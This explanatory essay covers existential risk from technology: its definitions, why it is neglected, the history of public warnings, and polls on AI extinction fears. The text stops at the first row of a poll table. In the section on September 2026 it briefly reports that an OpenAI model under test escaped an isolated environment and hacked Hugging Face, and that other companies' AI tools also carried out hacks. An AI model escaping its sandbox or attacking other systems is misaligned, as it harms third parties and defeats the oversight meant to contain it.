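# Public discussion of existential risk from technology, and government institutions that study it

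## What existential risk means and why it gets little attention

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945, scientists, campaigners and some officials have tried to make these risks a normal subject of public debate. Some also want governments to run permanent bodies that study the risks. The concern began with nuclear weapons and now includes engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence (AI) and a few other technologies.

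### What the terms cover

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect (one person, a group, everyone) and by whether the victims can recover. He called "existential" only those that affect everyone and allow no recovery, because they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The world wars don't qualify, since humanity as a whole recovered from them. This definition is very strict, and needlessly so according to *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*.

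A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) specified that the extinction must be "premature" and that the potential at stake is potential "for desirable future development". The second change makes the definition depend on value, so a civilisation that survives forever in a wretched condition has also suffered an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020), the best-known book on the subject, defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and names three ways this could happen: extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that "humanity" here does not exclude animals or whatever may succeed our species.

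A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not it would end humanity. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, use the term for hazards that would devastate or end humanity as a whole, so existential risks are the worst of these. Governments more often use the term "extreme risks" for low-probability events with very large impact.

Bostrom counts an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk because civilisation might never have recovered. A smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, does not qualify because humanity's potential would survive, even though the cities under attack could be destroyed.

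The usual example of the danger from engineered pathogens is mousepox. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for pest control modified this virus and accidentally made it far deadlier. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter in the annual report of the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, puts the death rate at 60% even among mice immune to the original strain. Bostrom gives 50% for vaccinated mice. Natural selection restrains ordinary diseases, since a germ that kills every host runs out of hosts. A designer could ignore that limit and combine high lethality, easy spread and a long delay before symptoms.

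For AI, Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the example of a badly chosen goal for a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Its makers tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The story is exaggerated, but it illustrates a simple failure in which the system pursues a goal that differs from the one its makers meant.

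Nobody can say precisely how probable these outcomes are, and the definition doesn't require it. Bostrom lists the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk because some people at the time feared it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but they were less sure then, and people have to decide based on what they know at the time. This reasoning also lets in any danger that nobody has yet ruled out, so a government can't use the definition alone to decide which warnings deserve money.

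Beckstead and Ord give a better argument for worrying more about technology than about asteroids. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, which is less than 2%. So the natural risk per century is probably lower than 1 in 500. We can't put a similar limit on the risk from nuclear weapons, because they have existed for less than a century. President Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

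### Foresight, forecasting and risk assessment

Beckstead and Ord ask governments to consider these dangers in horizon scanning, foresight programmes and assessments of risk and uncertainty. People often confuse these activities, but they answer different questions. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of new threats and opportunities. Suppose a scan finds a cheap desktop machine that prints DNA. A forecaster gives a probability for an outcome that can be checked later, such as a 20% chance that more than a thousand laboratories will own one by 2035. A risk assessor asks how likely it is that somebody will use the machine to build a dangerous virus, and how many people would die. A strategic foresight team works through several possible futures without predicting which will happen, perhaps including one where the manufacturers screen every order and one where they don't,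 and looks for decisions today that would work well in all of them.

### Why prevention attracts so little effort

Economists' standard explanation is that safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. A country that pays for prevention bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so every country has a reason to spend too little. Bostrom adds that most of the people who would benefit have not been born, so even a single world government acting purely for its living citizens would capture only a small fraction of the value. Future people might gladly pay the present generation to reduce the risk, but they have no way to do so.

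Governments find it harder to bargain over sharing the cost of a public good when the risk is new, because they have to agree on how big the danger is and have little basis for agreement without a precedent. Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from a research centre at Oxford, contrasts this with ordinary markets, where a few speculators can put a price on an event that has never happened even if everyone else ignores it.

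Short election cycles also give politicians little reason to work on dangers that may arrive decades later, and future generations have no vote. According to the Future of Humanity Institute brief, the costs of regulation fall on regulators and on particular industries, which lobby against it, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone. Hardly anyone notices safety measures while they work, so a minister who prevents a pandemic has little visible evidence of success.

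Existential risk also gets little attention because there is no past case to learn from. Societies learned to handle fires, floods and epidemics by suffering them repeatedly and improving their defences after each one. Bostrom observes that this method is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Individuals also have no memories of such a disaster, and people tend to judge a danger by how readily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the "availability heuristic". In a passage quoted in Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019), the writer Walsh applies the heuristic to disease, saying that people treat the threat to our existence as unreal because no human has watched a disease pose one.

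In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people with policy roles in AI or biotechnology, including civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several called existing governance highly reactive and thought better systems would come only after a sizeable disaster. In early 2020, a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The researchers found interviewees through trusted contacts and referrals, so the interviews show that some people at senior levels hold these views, but not how common the views are.

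All of these mechanisms would produce neglect even if the dangers were large. But someone who thinks the dangers are small would also expect little effort to reduce them, and would see nothing wrong with that. About 20 leading AI researchers took roughly this position at a 2009 meeting of their professional association. They doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and they wanted attention on shorter-term problems. Beckstead and Ord complain that the panel gave no reasons. That is fair, but the reasons for neglect don't establish how large the risk is either.

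### How bad people think extinction would be

Another possible cause is moral judgement. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because killing everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing.

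Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested that guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first confirmed that people object to extinction. Of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs preventing was 6.0 on a seven-point scale. They then gave 1,251 British participants a version of Parfit's puzzle without the nuclear war, comparing no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who gave the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

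In the plain version, only 50 of 213 people found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suspected that the others were thinking about the victims and overlooking the lost future, so they wrote four variants to test this. They repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They also repeated the plain and "utopia" versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

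| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors go on to a very long, far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

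Every variant raised the share, although the American result for sterilisation just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The zebra and sterilisation versions reduce the horror of billions of deaths, and with less horror in view more people notice that the last 20% are special. The reminder works on attention alone. It told participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, whereas extinction would leave none. That comes close to handing them the argument, and about half of the British group and six in ten of the Americans still didn't adopt it. The utopia version does more than remind. It changes the facts, because a wonderful future is now certain unless everyone dies, so the jump to 77% suggests that people care how good the future will be and don't normally assume it will be splendid. (The Americans in the first study expected it to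 be about as good as the present.)

Schubert and colleagues suggest that these judgements could partly explain why societies spend so little on existential risk, but they warn against reading the plain answers as considered views. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The explanation is probably limited, because even a person who cares only about immediate deaths has an overwhelming reason to prevent a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and much of what prevents such a catastrophe would also help prevent extinction. The judgements matter most when preventing extinction and preventing smaller catastrophes compete for the same money.

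Existential risk may get little attention because people rank other issues above it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran surveys and experiments in the United States and China between July 2022 and March 2024 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In their first survey, the median American gave extinction a 5% chance within a hundred years, and the median Chinese respondent 15%. When they asked Americans about extinction by itself, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But a separate American sample, asked to rank eight issues, placed extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

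Two experiments tried and failed to change what people wanted governments to do first. In one, participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which made the scale of extinction more vivid. The median probability at which they would put preventing extinction above everything else fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave it no more weight against healthcare or education than the control group did. In the other, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change participants' priorities.

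### Two proposals and the link between them

People who accept this account of neglect tend to make two proposals. The first is a public discussion that continues between disasters. The foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020 Annual Report* (2020) calls for "a more intensive and urgent global discussion". The second is a standing institution, meaning a permanent public body with its own mandate, staff and budget. The Future of Humanity Institute brief of 2014 asked for parts of this: a place for unprecedented technologies in governments' risk registers (official lists of major risks), and ways to hold decision-makers to account for the needs of future generations. Ord (2022) took the question to the United Nations in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, a contribution to its Human Development Report. In an earlier note from the Future of Humanity Institute,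 he had remarked that the UN did a lot on individual risks such as nuclear weapons but much less on existential risk as a whole.

The two proposals are meant to support each other. A body that studies improbable disasters is easy to cut when budgets are tight, because people don't see the disasters it helps prevent and most of those it benefits haven't been born. Public interest helps protect it, since a minister who defends its funding can point to voters who care, and an industry that lobbies against its advice meets some resistance. Public discussion, in turn, has no regular events to prompt it, because the disaster has never happened. A body that publishes a report every year gives journalists and legislators specific claims to dispute, and gives everyone else a steadier source than the latest alarming remark. Coleman and colleagues add that when experts and the public see a danger differently,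 people may not understand or accept the policies that experts recommend, which is another reason to keep the two together. Their American respondents rated governments well above companies, charities or individual citizens in ability to reduce the risk.

The link could also do harm. Bostrom, who wants far more work on these risks, warns that leaders could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties. This would be easier if the public were alarmed and an official body endorsed that alarm, unless the body were also willing to say when a fear is overblown.

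The body is also hard to start, because no one will fund it until the public is interested, and the public has little to discuss until the body exists. Bostrom thought that a major catastrophe short of extinction might one day provide the push, and called this the worst possible way to get people's attention. A catastrophe may not be necessary, since by 2024 Ord reported in *The Precipice revisited* that public awareness of the dangers of AI had increased significantly without an AI catastrophe.

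## How warnings about technology have reached the public

Since 1945, people have warned the public about possible disasters in a handful of ways. Scientists have issued statements, updated a symbol of danger each year and suspended their own experiments. Others have made films, written books, collected signatures or resigned from their jobs. Some of these efforts reached a hundred million people within days and then faded, while others reached far fewer but lasted for decades.

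### The Doomsday Clock and the Pugwash conferences

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of Chicago scientists who had helped develop the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. According to Physics World, one of its aims was to get scientists to take part in politics. The early issues were mimeographed collections of articles. By 1947 the editors wanted a cover with wider appeal, something like that of *Life*, but they had little money. According to the Nuclear Museum, the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a physicist from the bomb project, designed the cover for free. She had sat in on the scientists' meetings, and she drew a clock close to midnight to show how little time they thought was left. She set it at seven minutes to midnight partly because, in her words quoted in UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, it "looked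 good to [her] eye".

The first setting of the Doomsday Clock did not measure anything. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, then began moving the hands in response to events, starting with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and continued until he died in 1973. A board of experts now sets them every year. The hands were furthest from midnight at the end of the Cold War, at 17 minutes (Associated Press, *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight*, 2026). They were at 90 seconds in 2023 and 2024, and 89 in 2025 (Rogers, *Doomsday Clock 2026*, 2026). On 27 January 2026 the board moved them to 85 seconds, the closest ever (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement*, 2026). The Bulletin's website still showed that setting alongside its November issue (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *November 2026*). The board now also considers climate change, biological threats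 and AI.

The Doomsday Clock works mainly as a news event, giving journalists a fixed date and a number to compare with last year's. It is a poor gauge of risk, though. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended before the Bulletin could react. The Bulletin next moved it back to twelve minutes, after the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. The scale also has little room left before midnight. The board switched from minutes to seconds a few years ago, and nobody can say how much likelier a disaster is at 85 seconds than at 89.

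The other famous warning of the period came from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout. Russell gave a BBC radio talk on the danger that December, then turned its argument into the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a joint statement by scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Einstein signed it a few days before he died, and Russell presented it to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) quotes a letter to Einstein in which Russell wrote that bacteriological warfare might soon become as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

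The meeting took place in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, with 22 participants, and the Pugwash conferences have continued ever since. During the Cold War, they mainly allowed Soviet and Western scientists to talk privately about arms control when their governments were barely doing so. Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat, one of the manifesto's signatories, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Sundaram points out that Russell and Einstein both favoured a strong world government, yet Pugwash is loosely organised, with national groups that raise their own money and work in their own ways. This loose structure probably helped it last, since no single funder or government could shut it down.

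Pugwash did little to reach the general public. Its participants talked to each other and to officials. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Russell's Committee of 100 held the marches, and the Committee also used civil disobedience to express popular fear of the bomb.

### Asilomar and the scientists who stopped work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer then showed that bacteria would copy artificially combined DNA as they multiplied. Scientists discussed this work at a 1973 conference. Afterwards, in a letter published in *Science*, they told the heads of the American science academies that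 no hazard had yet been established but that prudence required taking the possibility seriously.

Berg and others went further in a second letter, asking colleagues everywhere to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until an international conference had discussed them. All of them apparently complied. The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. After three days the participants agreed to match the strictness of containment to each experiment's estimated risk, to develop safer bacteria and carrier DNA, and to keep postponing some of the most dangerous work, including experiments with DNA from pathogens. Sundaram reports that these recommendations became the basis for much of the later regulation in the United States and, broadly, elsewhere.

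Suspending your own work is a persuasive warning because it requires a sacrifice, unlike signing a letter about somebody else's technology. Berg's colleagues were at the start of an especially exciting period in their field, and Berg acknowledged that the pause might mean giving up worthwhile experiments.

A less generous reading is that the scientists regulated themselves to avoid outside regulation. Sundaram notes that the participants included about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers, a single bioethicist and a few journalists under an effective embargo. Biological warfare and gene therapy weren't on the agenda. She quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who complained that the scientists had defined the issue as a technical problem with a technical fix, leaving out what the research was for and how people might abuse it.

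The wider public joined the debate in the summer of 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held televised hearings and then imposed its own temporary ban. It appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. They questioned experts for months and concluded that the work could go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required. Ordinary people have examined few technologies so carefully, and they could do so here because the council had to make a decision about a particular building. The alarm then subsided as experiments accumulated without causing harm, and the authorities relaxed the rules.

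Researchers in nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI have all called for an "Asilomar moment", referring to the 1975 conference where scientists agreed on safety guidelines for genetic engineering. Agreement would be harder to reach in AI than it was in genetics, which was then a small field, based mostly in universities, where a few people could persuade nearly everyone who mattered.

### *The Day After* and nuclear winter

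Television could reach people who would never read a scientists' manifesto, and that reach made broadcasters nervous. The BBC commissioned *The War Game*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Britain, but decided in 1965 not to show it and didn't broadcast it until 1985.

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film in which Soviet missiles strike Kansas City and people in the nearby town of Lawrence slowly die from radiation. About 100 million people, roughly two in five Americans, watched it. ABC followed the film with a live debate whose guests included the astronomer Carl Sagan and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. President Reagan had seen the film at a private showing in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

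Surveys don't show that *The Day After* changed America's mind about nuclear war, though many people remember it that way. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University compared the answers of people interviewed by telephone before the broadcast with those of people interviewed just after it, and found almost no change in opinion. Their 1986 article, *Before and After The Day After*, described the results as unexpected. Writing in *American Psychologist* in 1985, the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak also reported a much smaller effect on attitudes than the film's supporters had hoped for and its opponents had feared.

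The film may still have had an effect. Publicity had started weeks earlier, so the people interviewed "before" the broadcast had already heard a great deal about it, and a survey taken right afterward can't detect effects that build up later. There was also little opinion left to change. Polls already showed large majorities in favour of freezing the number of nuclear weapons, and the campaign for a freeze had brought several hundred thousand people, perhaps a million, to a rally in New York in June 1982. By all accounts, the film did get people talking in schools and churches across the country.

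A film today has far more competition than when there were three television networks. In March 2026, the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the risks of AI. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had expected it to have a bigger impact, according to *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, an article reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

Sagan's other project that autumn was nuclear winter. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for months and cool the continents, so that famine could kill people in countries that had not been bombed. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the middle of the continents fell to between –15°C and –25°C. Earlier discussions of existential risk had lacked a specific physical mechanism like this one, by which a nuclear war might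 threaten everyone.

Carl Sagan announced the nuclear winter findings on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came free with American Sunday newspapers. The scientific paper appeared in *Science* almost eight weeks later. The group had shown the work to about a hundred scientists at a closed meeting that spring, but announcing it in a popular magazine with a political message attached made it look like a campaign, which mattered when later estimates were milder. The original model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without seasons or warmth from the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, found much milder cooling, and argued in *Foreign Affairs* that global extinction was now very unlikely. Journalists began to write about "nuclear autumn".

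Later work partly restored the case for nuclear winter. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used modern climate models and found that smoke from even a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs could cool the planet for years, though by far less than in Sagan's worst cases. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce. The phrase "nuclear winter" has stayed in ordinary language for four decades, but much of the public and some scientists came to believe that the theory had been debunked.

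### Essays, books and research centres

After the Cold War, most people stopped talking about nuclear war, and the next warnings concerned other technologies. In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. They might one day require only knowledge, rather than the rare materials and large industrial effort needed to build a bomb, and an engineered germ or a tiny robot could copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes once. Joy wanted humanity to give up some lines of research altogether.

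Newspapers around the world discussed the essay for months, largely because of who had written it. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had extrapolated the technology but left out society's responses to it, such as laws, protests and markets. Their example was the backlash against genetically modified food. Joy didn't set up an organisation to carry on the argument, and he later moved into venture capital. People still cite the essay, but it's hard to find anything that resulted from it.

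In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the odds that our present civilisation would survive to 2100 at no better than fifty-fifty. He also bet that by the end of 2020 an act of bioterrorism or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later took the other side. The outcome came to depend on whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident, which nobody has settled.

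In 2012 Rees also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Oxford already had the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in 2005. The two centres employed people to work on a subject that had previously been left to occasional essays. Their staff wrote papers, trained students, advised officials and were available to journalists. Some of their books found a large audience. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that advanced AI could escape human control, reached technology executives, and Elon Musk publicly recommended it.

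Ord wrote *The Precipice* at the Oxford institute. In it, he estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, compared with about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He presented these figures as rough personal judgements. Readers mostly remember the 1 in 6, which has probably brought the book as much attention as its argument has.

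The Oxford institute closed on 16 April 2024. By its own account, the university's philosophy faculty had barred it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and at the end of 2023 declined to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. Although the institute had money, famous books and growing public interest in its subject, it still needed the faculty's support to continue. By the time it closed, its former researchers were working at AI companies, charities and other institutes, and public discussion of the subject continued.

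### Short statements with many signatures

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the argument about AI a far larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company that July.

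Some researchers who shared the worry had refused to sign the earlier open letter because they disliked the six-month pause, the claims about current systems, or the comparison with GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, responded by reducing its own text to a single sentence of 22 words. Its statement, published in May 2023, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that it became much harder to dismiss the idea as science fiction. But the statement didn't commit its signatories to any action, and a chief executive could sign it and still order more chips.

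The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, again included a demand, this time for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its backers ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The leaders of the main AI companies, who had signed a statement in 2023, did not sign this one.

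In July 2026 more than 1,300 people who worked at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The request was mild, since it was for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown. It carried weight because the signatories were criticising a race in which their own employers were competing.

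### The warnings of September 2026

That July, an OpenAI model being tested in a supposedly isolated environment broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own AI tools had also carried out hacks. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports his view that the current pace of progress could extend into AI systems that improve themselves.

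Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was a 27-year-old mathematician who had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a thread on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the sentence that spread furthest, he wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready, and he appeared on CNN the same day.

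On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He estimated the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", and added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Many news stories conflated the two posts, although Coxon gave a deadline of about 2030 with no probability, while Hubinger's estimate ran to about 2036 and was a personal view that Anthropic had not endorsed. Both men said that current models could not cause extinction. In the CNN interview, as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon said the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure.

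Coxon's post had more than 125 million views when Mint covered it in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and more than 170 million the following week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI had more than ten times its usual readers. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, sold more copies of it on the Wednesday than in a normal week. A congressman fielded questions about the post at his daughter's hockey match, as did a minister in Miami at a Bible study. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, as did Musk, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four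 Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that by 20 September, 69% of Americans told pollsters they had followed news of companies calling for a slowdown.

Others had given similar warnings before this resignation, but without the same public reaction. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was "in peril". Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the public was less receptive to those earlier warnings, and that the Hugging Face break-in and a run of startling AI results then made it easier for a frightening story to spread. Lambert is an AI researcher who did not welcome the alarm, and he thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing.

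This is plausible, but other explanations fit just as well. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any of them vested. Hubinger's reply may have mattered even more. A company can usually dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled, but that's difficult when a senior colleague who is staying publicly agrees with him. Joe Rogan's podcast, which has an enormous audience, also happened to release an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent AI safety advocate, on the day of the resignation. It's impossible to tell from one case which of these factors was responsible.

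Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry argued that safety organisations had planned the episode to win favourable regulation. Coxon said he had consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. Lambert suspects that he also asked advocacy groups to help spread the post, which is normal practice, and calls the result "opportunistic media coordination". In either case, arranging a newspaper exclusive isn't enough to produce 170 million views, since most activists who arrange one don't reach that many people.

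The Wall Street Journal reported that only a fringe of industry experts still expected human extinction. An executive coach spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event in the San Francisco area, and none of them took the threat to humanity seriously.

### Why some discussions lasted

Audience size is a poor guide to how long a warning stayed in public discussion. *The Day After* had one of the largest audiences in television history, but surveys found little effect on opinion. The Doomsday Clock, which is still discussed, began on the cover of a small magazine. Discussion lasted longest where somebody had the job of raising the subject again. The Bulletin's board has to set the Clock every January whether or not nuclear war is in the news, and Pugwash's national groups always have another meeting to prepare. Rees's book and Joy's essay made similar arguments to similar readers three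 years apart, but Rees went on to help found a centre that pays people to keep working on the subject.

It also helped when a warning led to recurring decisions. After Asilomar, biologists planning experiments with recombinant DNA had to work out which level of containment they needed, and a committee had to check. Thousands of people took part in these routine discussions. The 2023 pause letter depended on a single decision by a handful of companies, and when they ignored it, the 30,000 signatories had nothing further to do.

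These are a few famous cases, however, and many committees with staff and annual reports have disappeared almost unnoticed. Public attention depends on the subject of a warning as well as the channel that carries it. Nuclear weapons stayed in the news for forty years because two hostile governments kept building them. When the Cold War ended, public interest collapsed, even though the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists kept updating the Doomsday Clock.

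Slow work and sudden attention also depend on each other more than this comparison implies. People who looked for information in September 2026 found a Wikipedia article, a book and experts ready to give interviews because others had spent twenty years producing them when hardly anyone was interested. It is unclear whether the new readers stayed. Specialists were still discussing the subject in early December, when Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* covered a second essay by Amodei on pacing the frontier. But Mowshowitz writes a long newsletter about AI every week and did so before the public had heard of Jacob Coxon, so his coverage doesn't show that the new readers were still interested.

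## Measuring whether the discussion has become mainstream

People who call existential risk a mainstream subject can mean that the public believes the danger is real, that people say they worry about it when asked, that they think of it unprompted, that journalists and politicians talk about it, or that anyone acts on it. A subject can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Nearly all the recent polls are about AI, and most are American.

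### How to measure each one

Pollsters measure belief by asking how likely an event is, ideally within a stated period. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50. It also asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the actual figure was 9%, so probably few people were hiding the belief for fear of looking irrational.

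Pollsters measure worry by asking people how concerned they are. In the best-known example, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans in 2023 how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Rethink Priorities objects that the answer could reflect how probable people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. When it instead asked how much people worried in daily life about any negative effects of AI, 72% said only a little or not at all.

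Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. The standard test is a question George Gallup first asked Americans about 90 years ago: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Newsbomb's *Gallup* explains that people answer in their own words, so an issue counts only if they think of it themselves. Asking people to choose from a printed list is easier but less strict, because the list reminds them of issues they had forgotten.

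Researchers measure how often the media and politicians mention existential risk by counting articles, speeches, hearings and bills. They can measure action by counting donations, letters to legislators, votes cast on the issue and laws passed. Support for a law in a poll counts as opinion rather than action.

### What the polls found

Pollsters have asked about extinction in different ways. Politico's pollster asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports concern about a potential threat to human survival. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll had people rate extinction alongside other risks such as job losses (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).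 Jain's *NEW POLL* (2026) presents a survey of registered voters conducted for the American magazine The Argument.

Two other polls from September 2026, the survey behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, concern harm in general rather than extinction. A campaign group commissioned the poll in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In the table, quotation marks show published wording and the rest is paraphrase.

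| Poll | Date | US sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
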